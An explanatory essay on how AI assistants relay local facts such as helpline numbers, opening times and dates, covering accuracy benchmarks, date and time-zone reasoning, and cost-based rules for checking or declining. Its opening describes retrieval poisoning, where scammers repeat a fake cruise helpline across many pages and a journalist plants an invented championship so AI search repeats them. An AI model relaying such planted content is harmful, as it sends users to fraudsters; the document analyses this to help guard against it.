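These calculations assume that whoever wrote a listing was trying to get it right. Alex Rivlin searched Google for Royal Caribbean's helpline before a cruise in Europe, and an AI Overview gave him a number that connected him to a scammer. The scammer knew what the company's shuttles in Venice cost and where they picked up passengers, and Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud* relays the Washington Post's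 finding that the same number was also listed online for other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess.

Scammers post a phone number they control on review sites and message boards, presenting it as a company's helpline. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number* quotes the Post's explanation that Google may suggest the number if enough pages repeat it, and that AI Overviews and ChatGPT may rely on similar clues. Fifty posts by one scammer are no better evidence than one, but a system that counts pages treats them as wide agreement. An assistant could have noticed that rival cruise lines don't normally share a helpline.

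People telephone to check other details, so a false telephone number undermines those checks too. An assistant that refers a user to the organiser but takes the number from a message board defeats the purpose of the referral. According to the text held by the AI Incident Database, Royal Caribbean told the Post that it shows its number on its websites, apps and invoices, but Rivlin had looked in the app and not found it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's information can take time to update after someone removes the false pages.

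Google told the Post that it was still working on "rarer queries like these". Questions about a small town's market are also rare, and a single page can supply the whole answer. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, tested this by publishing a blog post that said he had won the "South Dakota International Hot Dog Eating Championship", an event he had invented. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing his victory. In a New York Times article, which the Miami Herald carried as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Google replied that most such examples are searches nobody would really make. That is a fair point about Germain's test, but people do search for little-known events.

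Place records can also contain planted entries. PinMeTo mentions a London investigation that found drug dealers posing as pharmacies on Google Maps and using the addresses of real businesses.

AI-written pages can cause trouble without any fraud, as the Weldborough hot springs showed. They are also becoming common in local news, where many events get their only coverage. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that AI had written some or all of about 9% of new articles, mostly in smaller, local outlets and rarely with any disclosure. Such an article may well be accurate, but if a model wrote it from an old directory entry, it is another copy of the old details, with no sign of where they came from.

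### How often assistants relay wrong details

Suzgun and colleagues also measured how well chatbots find recent facts. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services, and they put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search on. The questions covered details such as a host city, a date, or the time and place of a car crash. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly overall. Scores ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

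The researchers asked one day's questions both with five possible answers and without them, as a person asking about a market would. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so this gap is probably more useful now than the scores.

Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find relevant material, often on very local matters, and another 32.7% from relying on a source that covered the same topic but had different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. A chatbot that opens the organiser's page will therefore usually get the time right, but finding that page is harder. Outdated information and confused timeframes caused just 1.8% of the errors, but the questions were about that day's news. The share could be much larger for opening hours, because far more old pages about them remain online.

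Citations were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship between citation and accuracy, but a user can't tell whether an answer is right by whether it has a link.

*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a check of Google's AI Overviews and the sources they link to. Oumi, a company whose platform lets customers build fact-checking models, ran the check at the request of the New York Times. Oumi put questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, to Google Search and could assess 1,609 of the resulting overviews. About 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported, meaning that the cited sources backed every claim in the overview.

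One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. According to the Miami Herald article, the three links beneath the answer led to a Facebook page without the date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A user who opened all three would have learned that the date was doubtful, but not which year was right.

On 158 questions that Oumi put to both an older and a newer version of AI Overviews, the share of all answers that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. The Times reports these figures as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%. An unsupported claim can also be true. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the same page. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes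 and doesn't resemble real searches. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores, which answers the objection about mistakes but not the one about real searches.

Tests of business details are closer to what people ask assistants, but the companies that run them tend to sell products for fixing the errors. Searchable, which sells tools for tracking how AI systems describe brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity more than 72,000 questions about British high-street retailers and checked the answers against each retailer's verified information. Retail Focus reports that one answer in 16 was false. Answers gave the wrong postcode one time in ten, even though the questions named the town, and 15% of the wrong locations were at least 20 miles away. Perplexity was wrong in 10% of cases, Gemini in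 5% and ChatGPT in 4%.

Searchable's headline figure, that 64% of retailers had at least one false fact, is consistent with an error rate of one answer in 16. If errors were independent, 16 answers about a shop would include at least one mistake with probability 1 − (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 64%.

In another Searchable test, of 165 London firms, AI answers contained at least one false fact about half of the smaller firms and 32% of the larger ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong*. Searchable's co-founder attributes the difference to small shops having little information online. This is plausible, but Searchable sells online visibility and has a commercial interest in that explanation.

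AI models are particularly weak at recognising that a place has closed. VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark* tested models from four companies, with and without web search, on 345 requests about places in more than 50 cities in February and March 2026. All seven configurations gave advice on booking a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had closed permanently. VOYGR, which sells a service that checks whether businesses are open, reports that even the best model recommended a non-existent, closed or misplaced venue 8% of the time. That figure seems to be 100% minus an accuracy score of 92%. Because the score counts such errors double, the figure would not be the simple share of recommendations that were wrong. VOYGR also used Gemini to judge the answers against Google Search and Maps, so an answer that repeated an error in Maps would have passed.

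Birdeye, which sells software for managing local businesses' listings and reviews, ran 2,400 "near me" searches in Illinois for dentists, other healthcare providers, restaurants and self-storage. Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers* reports that Google and Bing did best, while the AI assistants returned some businesses that were invented, closed or too far away. ChatGPT located businesses accurately in cities but less accurately in more remote areas. Near Media gives no separate error rate for healthcare, so the results don't show whether assistants are more reliable about clinics than about restaurants.

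## Dates, clock times and what models get wrong about them

An assistant can find the right page and still send someone on the wrong evening. If an organiser lists a market for "Saturdays from 18:00", the assistant has to work out which Saturday the user means and whether 18:00 still applies. This takes four separate abilities:

- knowing today's date
- turning a phrase such as "this Saturday" into a calendar date
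- calculating across time zones and clock changes
- knowing whether a published time is still current

A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. Software can supply the date and do the calculations exactly, but it can't calculate whether the organiser changed the hours last week.

### Why a model has no clock

A language model's parameters are fixed and don't track the current date, so if the software passes on only the user's words, the model has to guess the date from its training data.

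*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) measures this guess in two ways. The researchers asked models for the current year, and they also gave them openings such as "In 1960 there" to see whether they continued with "was" or with "is" or "will". The year at which the past tense gives way to the present or future is the model's implicit current year. In 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, it was on average about ten months away from the date on which the training data ended, but people may use a model for years after that date.

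Telling a model the year only partly corrects this. The researchers put a year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. A small model that they had trained with such prompts gave the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched that year for only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest models in the study, gave the right year every time, but its tenses matched for 53.3%. The target years ran from 1900 to 2250, so most were far from any date an assistant would need. Still, a model that correctly gives the date as October 2026 might describe a festival held the previous spring as still to come.

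Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude website and mobile apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. That system prompt doesn't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, so developers shouldn't assume that Claude knows the date there. Even in an app, the date will be wrong if the user returns to a conversation two days later and the software hasn't updated it.

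OpenAI advises developers to leave the date out of their prompts for GPT-5.5 because the model already has the current date in UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the standard from which local times are calculated). That may not be the user's date. At 17:30 on Saturday 24 October 2026 in Los Angeles, it is already 00:30 on Sunday in UTC. If a user there asks about a market "this Saturday", an assistant that counts forward from Sunday will answer for 31 October, a week late. The assistant needs the user's time zone as well as the date.

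### Which Saturday?

Even with today's date, an assistant still has to decide whether to count forwards or backwards to the Saturday the user means.

Two recent projects give models opposite instructions for interpreting relative dates. *PACE* (2026), which concerns hidden conflicts in users' requests, has rules for checking whether a test request makes sense. The model must resolve phrases such as "this Saturday morning" against a reference date, using the most natural reading for someone talking to an assistant. If a booking falls in the past, the request is invalid, and the model should preferably repair it with a future phrase or an explicit date. *MemFuse* (2026) is about answering questions from records of past events, so a weekday without a date means the most recent one, which may be today. If the model can't confidently work out the date, it must report a confidence below 0.6 instead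 of inventing a date.

An assistant needs to work out whether "Saturday" refers to a past or future date. The verb usually makes this easy, since "Was the market busy on Saturday?" is about the past and "When does the market open on Saturday?" is about the future. "Next Saturday" is harder because some people mean the coming Saturday and others mean the one after it. The assistant can't calculate which one the user means, so it should give the date it has assumed or ask.

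### An hour that happens twice

British clocks go back an hour on Sunday 25 October 2026, when 02:00 summer time becomes 01:00. Suppose the timetable for an English seaside town lists a last bus at 01:30 that night, and the journey takes 45 minutes.

| UTC | Clock in the town | Hours ahead of UTC |
|---|---|---|
| 00:29 | 01:29 | 1 |
| 00:30 | 01:30 | 1 |
| 00:31 | 01:31 | 1 |
| 00:59 | 01:59 | 1 |
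| 01:00 | 01:00 | 0 |
| 01:01 | 01:01 | 0 |
| 01:30 | 01:30 | 0 |

When the clocks go back, they show 01:30 twice, an hour apart. If the bus leaves at the earlier 01:30, it arrives 45 minutes later at 01:15 UTC, which is also 01:15 local time, 15 minutes before the clock time at which it left. If it leaves at the later 01:30, it arrives at 02:15. An assistant that adds 45 minutes to 01:30 gets 02:15 either way, which is an hour too late for the earlier bus. Someone who plans for the later departure could also miss the last bus by an hour.

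The timetable entry doesn't show which 01:30 the company means. An assistant should give both possibilities and say that the bus company can confirm which is correct.

When British clocks go forward on 28 March 2027, they jump from 00:59 to 02:00, so there is no 01:30. If a user asks what time a 01:30 bus that night will leave in UTC, the assistant should say that 01:30 does not exist on that date. The traveller then knows that something is wrong with the timetable, which a confident conversion would hide.

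Clock changes also affect calls between countries. Britain is normally five hours ahead of New York, but in 2026 American clocks go back a week after British ones, on 1 November, so for that week the difference is four hours. Someone in New York who wants to ring an English box office when it opens at 10:00 on Monday 26 October should call at 06:00, not 05:00.

### CivilTime-Bench

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), by researchers in Isfahan, Oxford and Tehran, presents CivilTime-Bench, a test on cases like these. The title refers to the fact that one minute after 1:59 can be 3:00.

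The test has 11 types of task. Three concern clock changes: times in a skipped hour, times in a repeated hour when the question specifies which occurrence it means, and ambiguous times for which the model must give both possibilities or abstain. In the others, a model has to:

- add minutes to a local time, including in places such as Kathmandu, which is 5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC
- convert times across the International Date Line
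- find the date of "this Monday", "the Monday after next" or "two Fridays from now"
- count business days
- find the first weekday after the 15th of the following month
- give the start and end of a period
- give the week number under an international standard
- find the first day of a week, for example when weeks start on Sunday

Each correct answer is a date or week number, a single time with its offset from UTC, a start and end time, a pair of times for a clock reading that occurs twice, or `ABSTAIN` if no valid time exists under the question's rules. For the bus on 25 October, the answer would be the pair `2026-10-25T01:30:00+01:00||2026-10-25T01:30:00+00:00`. For the 01:30 in March, the answer would be `ABSTAIN`, unless the question included a rule for missing times.

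A time that is off by even one minute scores zero. Separate rates measure how often a model abstains when it should and how often it abstains when it shouldn't. Both matter because a model that always abstained would catch every impossible time but be useless for everything else.

The researchers used a program to generate 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions. They also had a set of 500 questions, called HumanTime-500, that are more realistic and cover topics such as scheduling and billing deadlines. Despite the name, GPT-5 Pro wrote these questions, and three people checked them. The table gives the percentage of these 500 that each model answered correctly.

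| Model | Format not stated | Format stated | Format and eight examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 63.6 | – |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 41.4 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 51.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | failed run | 28.8 | 42.2 | 39.6 |

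The first column partly tests whether models can guess the answer format, because the prompt didn't explain it. The scoring program could accept the format of only 54.0% of Phi-4's answers and 29.4% of Qwen's. Once the prompt stated the format, all of Phi-4's answers followed it, but more than half were still wrong, so a correctly formatted time is not evidence that the time is right.

GPT-5-nano seems to get worse when it has eight examples to follow, but that is probably an illusion. The run produced answers to only 412 of the 500 questions, and the researchers counted the missing ones as wrong. The model got 339 right, which is 82% of those it answered. With two examples the equivalent figure is 80%. (The missing questions may have been harder than the rest.)

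Fine-tuning (further training) on the 60,011 generated questions raised four open models' scores on the generated test to between 74.6% and 86.6%. The three with valid results on the realistic questions scored only 36.6% to 45.2% there. Phi-4 did better with no extra training and a plain statement of the format. A small part of the drop may come from an inconsistency in the answer key, which records week-number answers as weeks in the generated set but as dates in the realistic one. This affects 25 of the 500 questions, so it could explain at most 5 percentage points of a drop of 36 to 47.

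The generated questions are also a poor test of whether a model detects ambiguity. For 964 of the 1,134 questions about ambiguous times, the correct answer is the same time given twice, which the scoring program treats as one time. A model could get these right without taking into account that a clock reading can occur twice.

All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The open ones have at most 14 billion parameters, and in the prompting tests the researchers limited answers to 128 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room to work through a calculation. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for current leading models, which would probably do much better. The scores are a reason not to trust a small model's unaided arithmetic, but they don't show how often a leading assistant gets a date wrong.

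Some of the tasks closely resemble what users ask, particularly adding a journey time to a departure time and finding "the Monday after next". Others are less relevant, such as finding a week number, which few people need when planning an evening out. The questions also supply the starting date, time and time zone, so they can't test whether an assistant knows what day it is. The business-day tasks skip weekends but not local public holidays, so an answer marked correct could send someone to an office that is closed for a holiday.

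Two older tests from 2024, Test of Time and TRAM, a large collection of questions about time, dealt mainly with the order and duration of events and with temporal logic. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 95.2% on TRAM's multiple-choice questions, so we can no longer learn much from them. The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars* describes a 2025 test with pictures of clocks and calendars, in which even the best model got a fifth of the date calculations wrong.

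### Other calendars and missing dates

Some events follow a calendar other than the standard Gregorian one, so an assistant asked when a Lunar New Year market takes place needs to convert the date. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested conversion between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (an Indian calendar). A typical question gave today's date in one calendar and asked what the date would be in another calendar some days or weeks later. Other questions asked about a festival in a past or future year.

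Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% accuracy on calendar conversion questions covering 1960 to 2060. They did worse at converting dates into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. They also did worse when the starting date was in the future, which is a problem for anyone planning a trip. The festival questions resemble ones users ask, but few users would ask for the Hebrew date 40 days from now.

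Miao and colleagues then built an agent that wrote a short program for each question and looked up equivalent dates with a conversion tool. The agent averaged 95.31%. The researchers had used the same tool to produce the correct answers, so any mistake in it would have gone unnoticed. Calculated dates for Islamic festivals may also be off by a day, because in some countries the authorities decide when an Islamic month begins by looking for the new moon.

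Code did not help GPT-5 in a different kind of test. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) used 600 generated puzzles, each combining a historical event with clues such as a month, a weekday or a zodiac year. The model had to find every date that fitted, up to six per puzzle. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55.3% and no other model solved more than 37%. When the researchers replaced the clues with explicit dates, GPT-5 solved 84.7%. The 29-point difference suggests that the model's main difficulty was supplying the facts behind the clues, not combining the dates.

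Web search improved the results but did not close this gap. Letting GPT-5 run code made it slightly worse on the original puzzles, with or without web search. A program can intersect sets of dates perfectly, but it is of little use if one of the sets is wrong. The conversion tool in SPAN, by contrast, supplied the facts that the models lacked. The puzzles are artificial, but many real questions also require a fact before a calculation, such as "Is the museum open on the Monday after the festival?"

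*Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference* (Zhang and Rayz, 2025) uses a task even further from everyday use. Zhang and Rayz asked four models to rate, from 0 to 1, how close an event was to a given "now". The models gave the highest ratings to events near the present, as they should, but this is little evidence of whether they would pick the right Saturday.

### How models read a written date

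Models read text as tokens, which can split words and numbers in awkward places. Gemma 3 splits "2034" into four digits and "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, into "O", "kt" and "oba". Such splits could plausibly cause mistakes with dates.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the splitting of dates explains errors mainly in languages with little training data and in rarer date formats. They translated 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, wrote the dates in four formats for each language, and tested 20 models on the resulting 15,000 questions. In languages with plenty of training data, models often handled split digits well, and errors were better predicted by how neatly the models' internal representations placed the years in order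 along a line, whereas in Hausa the splitting of dates was the better predictor.

The scores don't simply follow the amount of training data, however. GPT-4o got 70.0% right in German, 54.3% in English and 51.7% in Hausa. The researchers asked for final answers without worked reasoning, so the test shows how models handle dates when they answer directly.

The study's questions are plain calculations, and some are close to what a traveller might ask. For an English-speaking user, the greater danger is misreading the date in the reply. In one of the study's formats, 3 July 2023 appears as "03/07/2023", which most Americans would read as 7 March. Writing the month as a word avoids this mistake.

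### Whether a published time is still current

The couple on Mount Misen may have had a ropeway time that was once correct but had since changed. If so, better arithmetic would not have helped them. Models are not good at recognising when their own knowledge is out of date.

The best measurements come from medicine, where official advice also changes. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 gave the current answer to 70.7% of questions and an outdated one to 15.1%, so just over half of its failures were answers that had once been right. These percentages can't be applied to opening times, because medical guidelines change more slowly than a market's hours and are better documented.

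Old material in a model's context can also mislead it. *MINED* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text and found that they were vulnerable to context from the wrong period, especially the past. Smaller open models were the most vulnerable. An assistant that reads last year's poster may therefore give last year's date, even if it can correctly state the current year.

Date arithmetic can identify some old posters. Suppose a poster advertises a market on "Saturday 25 October" without giving a year. In 2026, 25 October is a Sunday, so the poster is either for another year, such as 2025, or contains a mistake. "Saturday 24 October" would fit 2026, but also 2020 and 2015, so a match doesn't prove that a poster is current.

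### The date of the night market

Let the Thursday on which the user asks about the Riverside night market be 22 October 2026, and let Riverside be in England. If Monday is day 1, Thursday is day 4 and Saturday is day 6. The user is planning a visit, so the assistant counts forward:

(6 − 4) mod 7 = 2 days, which gives Saturday 24 October 2026.

Under the backward-looking rule in *MemFuse*, the assistant would count back (4 − 6) mod 7 = 5 days to 17 October, when the market is already over. ("Mod 7" means the remainder after division by seven, which keeps the count within a week.)

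This establishes which day the user means, but not whether the market runs that day. A market held on the first Saturday of each month would next open on 7 November.

A model can probably do this sum unaided, but an ordinary date library will do it exactly, so there is little reason to rely on the model. The same goes for converting between time zones. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) describes a typical tool that returns the current time and converts a time between named zones such as America/New_York. Unlike a fixed offset such as "UTC+1", a named zone includes the rules for clock changes. But if the model leaves out the original time zone, this tool uses the zone of the computer it runs on, which may be in another country.

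The reply should then give the weekday, the date, the month as a word and the year, as in "Saturday 24 October 2026". A user who meant the following week can immediately see the misunderstanding, which they could miss if the reply said "this Saturday". If the user is asking from abroad, the assistant should add that the opening time is in UK time.

The clocks go back a few hours after the market opens. If the market closes at 01:00, it closes on Sunday 25 October, when 01:00 happens twice. The assistant needn't mention this to someone who plans to leave at nine. But if the user asks about the last bus at 01:30, it should explain that there are two 01:30s that night and that the bus company knows which one the timetable refers to.

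## How sure an assistant should be before someone sets out

An assistant may have the right Saturday for the night market but be unsure when it opens. Whether it should check before answering depends on how likely the time is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be for the user, and how much effort checking would take.

### When a check pays

Let p be the probability that a detail is right, which depends mostly on where it came from, and let W be the cost to the user of acting on it if it is wrong. If the assistant answers straight away, the expected cost is

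(1 − p)W.

A check costs c, mostly in waiting time, whether or not it finds anything. If the detail is wrong, the check catches the error with probability d, and the user avoids the bad trip. Some errors slip through, so the expected cost with a check is

c + (1 − p)(1 − d)W.

Checking pays when it lowers the expected cost, which simplifies to

d(1 − p)W > c.

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

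The value of d depends on what the assistant checks against. If a second directory copied its hours from the first, it has the same errors, so d is zero and reading it is a waste of time however much is at stake.

The formula also assumes that a check never rejects a correct detail. If it rejects correct details with probability f, and the user then gives up a trip worth V, checking is worthwhile only when d(1 − p)W > c + fpV. A check also has no value if it cannot change the user's decision, however much uncertainty it removes, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*

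Finally, the check must not close off any options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests AI agents in 60 small simulated worlds. In some of them, reading a record prevents the agent from doing something later. Similarly, a call to the box office might take so long that the user misses the bus.

### Three trips at 90%

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of each of three details: that a café five minutes' walk away is open, that a night market an hour away is on this Saturday, and that the last ropeway down a mountain leaves at 17:30. A mistake about the café wastes 10 minutes of walking, and a mistake about the market wastes 120 minutes of travel. A mistake about the ropeway could leave the user on the mountain overnight, which is harder to measure in minutes, but suppose the user would give up 6,000 minutes (100 hours) to avoid it.

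A check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. The assistant can also decline to give the detail and refer the user to the café, organiser or ropeway operator. We assume for now that the user then makes a 10-minute phone call and always gets the right answer. The table shows how many minutes the user can expect to lose with each response.

| Trip | Answer at once | Check, then answer | Decline and refer |
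|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Night market | 12 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Last ropeway | 600 | 122 | 10 |

The assistant should answer the question about the café, check the detail about the market, and refer the ropeway passenger to the operator, although it is equally sure of all three details. With these figures, checking becomes better than answering once a mistake wastes more than 25 minutes, and referring becomes better than checking at 400 minutes.

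The formula also gives the confidence at which the assistant can skip the 2-minute check. This is 75% for the café, 97.9% for the market and 99.96% for the ropeway.

Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for AI agents that act on remembered facts. In their example, a user supplied a shipping address sixty days ago, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. The agent can use the address for routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable, and should decline to send the item if it can't confirm the address. As the potential harm from a mistake increases, the best first step changes from going ahead to checking and then to declining, as long as the check is fallible and takes little enough effort.

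The assistant can reasonably decline without trying a check, because the passenger should ring the operator even if the check finds nothing wrong with the ropeway time. That result only lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 2.2%. If a mistake would lose the passenger 6,000 minutes, the expected loss is still about 130 minutes.

Sometimes it is easier to reduce the harm a mistake would cause than to make the mistake less likely. Someone who arrives at the Riverside market at 18:00 will find it open whichever listing is right, and will miss at most the first hour. A hiker who plans to take a ropeway an hour before the last one listed has some protection against an error in the timetable.

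### Chow's rule and the cost of declining

Researchers in pattern recognition have studied for decades how sure a system should be before it answers when it cannot check. Chow's rule, from 1970, sets out when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should reject a case instead of guessing. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of c, the classifier should answer only if its most likely category has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the threshold is 0.8. A probability of 0.88 then leads to the same decision as 0.96, so an assistant needs a precise estimate only near the threshold.

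For a trip, let k be the cost of declining. Answering is better when (1 − p)W < k, or

p > 1 − k/W.

With k at 10 minutes, the threshold is 91.7% for the market and 99.8% for the ropeway. For the café it is zero, because a wasted walk takes no longer than the phone call.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) turns the same trade-off into a score for answering questions. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer adds 0.15 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 0.85 and abstaining leaves it unchanged. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is 0.15p − 0.85(1 − p) = p − 0.85, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 85%.

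The penalty for declining to answer can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty that depends on the case. An assistant needs the penalty to vary because referring someone to an office is much less useful on a Saturday night, when the office is shut.

The 10 minutes in the table assumed that everyone makes the call. Suppose instead that one user in ten gives up on the market, and that a successful evening there is worth 180 minutes to them. Giving up loses them nothing if the market is off, but it is on with a probability of 90%, so the average loss is 0.9 × 180 = 162 minutes. The expected cost of the referral rises to

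0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 162 ≈ 25 minutes,

about twice that of answering without a check. A refusal that keeps everyone at home costs the full 162 minutes.

Chow's rule also depends on good estimates of p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong. This matters most for dangerous trips. An assistant that is 99.97% confident in a ropeway time passes the 99.96% threshold for skipping a check, but it should still check or refer, because nobody can estimate the reliability of a web page that precisely.

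### The bank and the airport

Philosophers have long argued about whether higher stakes also change what a person knows. Black and Murphy (2005), in *Avoiding the Dogmatic Commitments of Contextualism*, quote the two best-known examples, both of which concern logistics.

In Keith DeRose's bank case, he and his wife are deciding on a Friday whether to deposit their paychecks or come back the next day. Two weeks earlier, he found the bank open until noon on a Saturday. In one version, a wasted trip would do no great harm. He says he knows the bank will be open, and most people would agree that he does. In the other, they have just written a very large check, which will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. When his wife points out that the bank may have changed its hours, he admits he doesn't know and goes to make sure.

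In Stewart Cohen's airport case, a passenger called Smith looks at an itinerary from his travel agent and says he knows that the flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have a very important meeting at the Chicago airport, overhear him. They worry about a misprint or a late schedule change, so they agree that Smith doesn't really know and go to ask the airline.

In both cases the evidence is the same whether the stakes are high or low. For the bank, the argument that higher stakes demand better evidence goes like this:

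1. If you know that the bank will be open, it is rational to act as if it will be. Baril, in *Pragmatic encroachment in accounts of epistemic excellence*, attributes this principle to Fantl and McGrath.
2. With the cheque at risk, it is not rational for DeRose to drive home without checking.
3. So, with the cheque at risk, he does not know that the bank will be open.
4. With nothing much at risk, he does know, on the same evidence.
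5. Therefore the evidence that knowledge requires depends on the stakes.

Those who take the conclusion literally believe in pragmatic encroachment, the view that a person's practical situation partly determines what they know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, contextualists, including DeRose and Cohen, hold instead that the standard for using the word "know" correctly shifts with the speaker's situation, much as the standard for "tall" may. On this view, Smith can truly say that he knows while Mary truly says that he doesn't.

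Cohen gives another argument against saying that Smith knew all along. Mary and John would then have to say something like "We know the flight stops in Chicago, but we still need to check", which Cohen finds hard to make sense of.

Black and Murphy reply that this sounds odd only because it suggests that Mary and John need to check in order to know. It no longer sounds odd if they have another reason to check. For example, a scientist may know that a result is true but need more evidence to win a grant. Mary and John's evidence leaves some chance of error, and reducing that chance by checking makes them more likely to meet their contact. In the cost formula, p is the same for Smith and for Mary, and only W differs. Black and Murphy therefore reject step 1, since they think a person can know something and still have good reason not to rely on it yet.

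Other critics try to keep some connection between knowledge and action. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* (2018) examines the idea that knowing the bank is open gives a person a reason to wait until Saturday, but that something else can defeat that reason even though the person still knows the bank is open. Boyd, in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, objects that the argument conflates two kinds of judgment.

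### Do people withdraw "I know" when the stakes rise?

The argument relies on a testable claim about how people talk. Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, gave 4,504 people in fifteen countries either a low-stakes or a high-stakes version of the bank case. In both, a man called Bob says he knows the bank will be open. Among the 3,530 people who correctly recalled how important the deposit was, 85% of the low-stakes group and 82% of the high-stakes group agreed that Bob knew. The figures fell to 63% and 58% on a stricter question, which offered the alternative that Bob only thought he knew.

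These differences are far smaller than the switch from knowledge to ignorance that the philosophers had expected. But both versions of the story ended by confirming that the bank would be open, an assurance DeRose and his wife didn't have.

Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, found a much larger effect using a different method, introduced by Dinges and Zakkou. Participants imagined saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and then getting a phone call. After a call about dinner and watering the plants, 7% no longer stood by the claim, compared with 53% after learning that a late deposit would be a disaster and 95% after hearing evidence that the bank might be closed on Saturdays.

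The effect held when the speaker had said that a colleague, Peter, knew. It also held in a second experiment, which included only people who had chosen "I know" for themselves; 43% of them withdrew the claim when the stakes rose. But when asked whether they stood by the claim, participants could answer only "I do" or "I don't", so they could not choose "I know, but I'll make sure", which is what Black and Murphy would recommend.

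A third method is to ask how much evidence someone needs before they know. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) asked this in 17 populations and found that the stakes affected people's answers. When the same study fixed the evidence and asked whether the person knew, the stakes made no detectable difference. In a similar earlier experiment by Pinillos, the median participant thought a student needed to proofread an unimportant paper twice to know that it had no typos, and an important one five times. Rose and colleagues point out that the effect persists with "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes" in place of "knows". The effect may therefore show how careful people think the student should be, rather than what they think knowledge is.

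An assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute, because everyone involved agrees that Mary and John should ask the airline and disagrees only about whether Smith knew. On either view, an assistant should check more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences.

An assistant is usually in Smith's position, answering from a document for someone whose plans it doesn't know. If Smith says "I know it stops in Chicago," he invites Mary to rely on his standard of evidence. He could instead say "My itinerary shows a stop in Chicago," which is true by both their standards and lets Mary decide whether an itinerary is good enough.

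### Stakes the assistant cannot see

Users often don't say why they are asking. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that even designers of classifiers usually lack information about error costs, and a question about opening hours reveals very little about how much a wrong answer would matter. The assistant may still have some clues, such as the distance, the time of day, or a mention of a flight or a job interview.

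Without such clues, the assistant can use an average. Suppose that 95% of the people who ask about the café would lose 10 minutes if it were closed, and that the other 5% have an interview there and would give up 600 minutes to avoid the mistake. The average W is 39.5 minutes. The expected loss per person is 3.95 minutes if the assistant answers everyone without checking and 2.79 minutes if it always checks, so a few high-stakes users justify a check that most users don't need.

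The assistant could also ask, "Are you meeting someone there?" If the question takes half a minute, and the assistant then answers the casual visitors and refers the interviewees to the café, the expected loss of time falls to 1.95 minutes. The question would be pointless for the ropeway, because every passenger needs the operator's timetable whatever they say.

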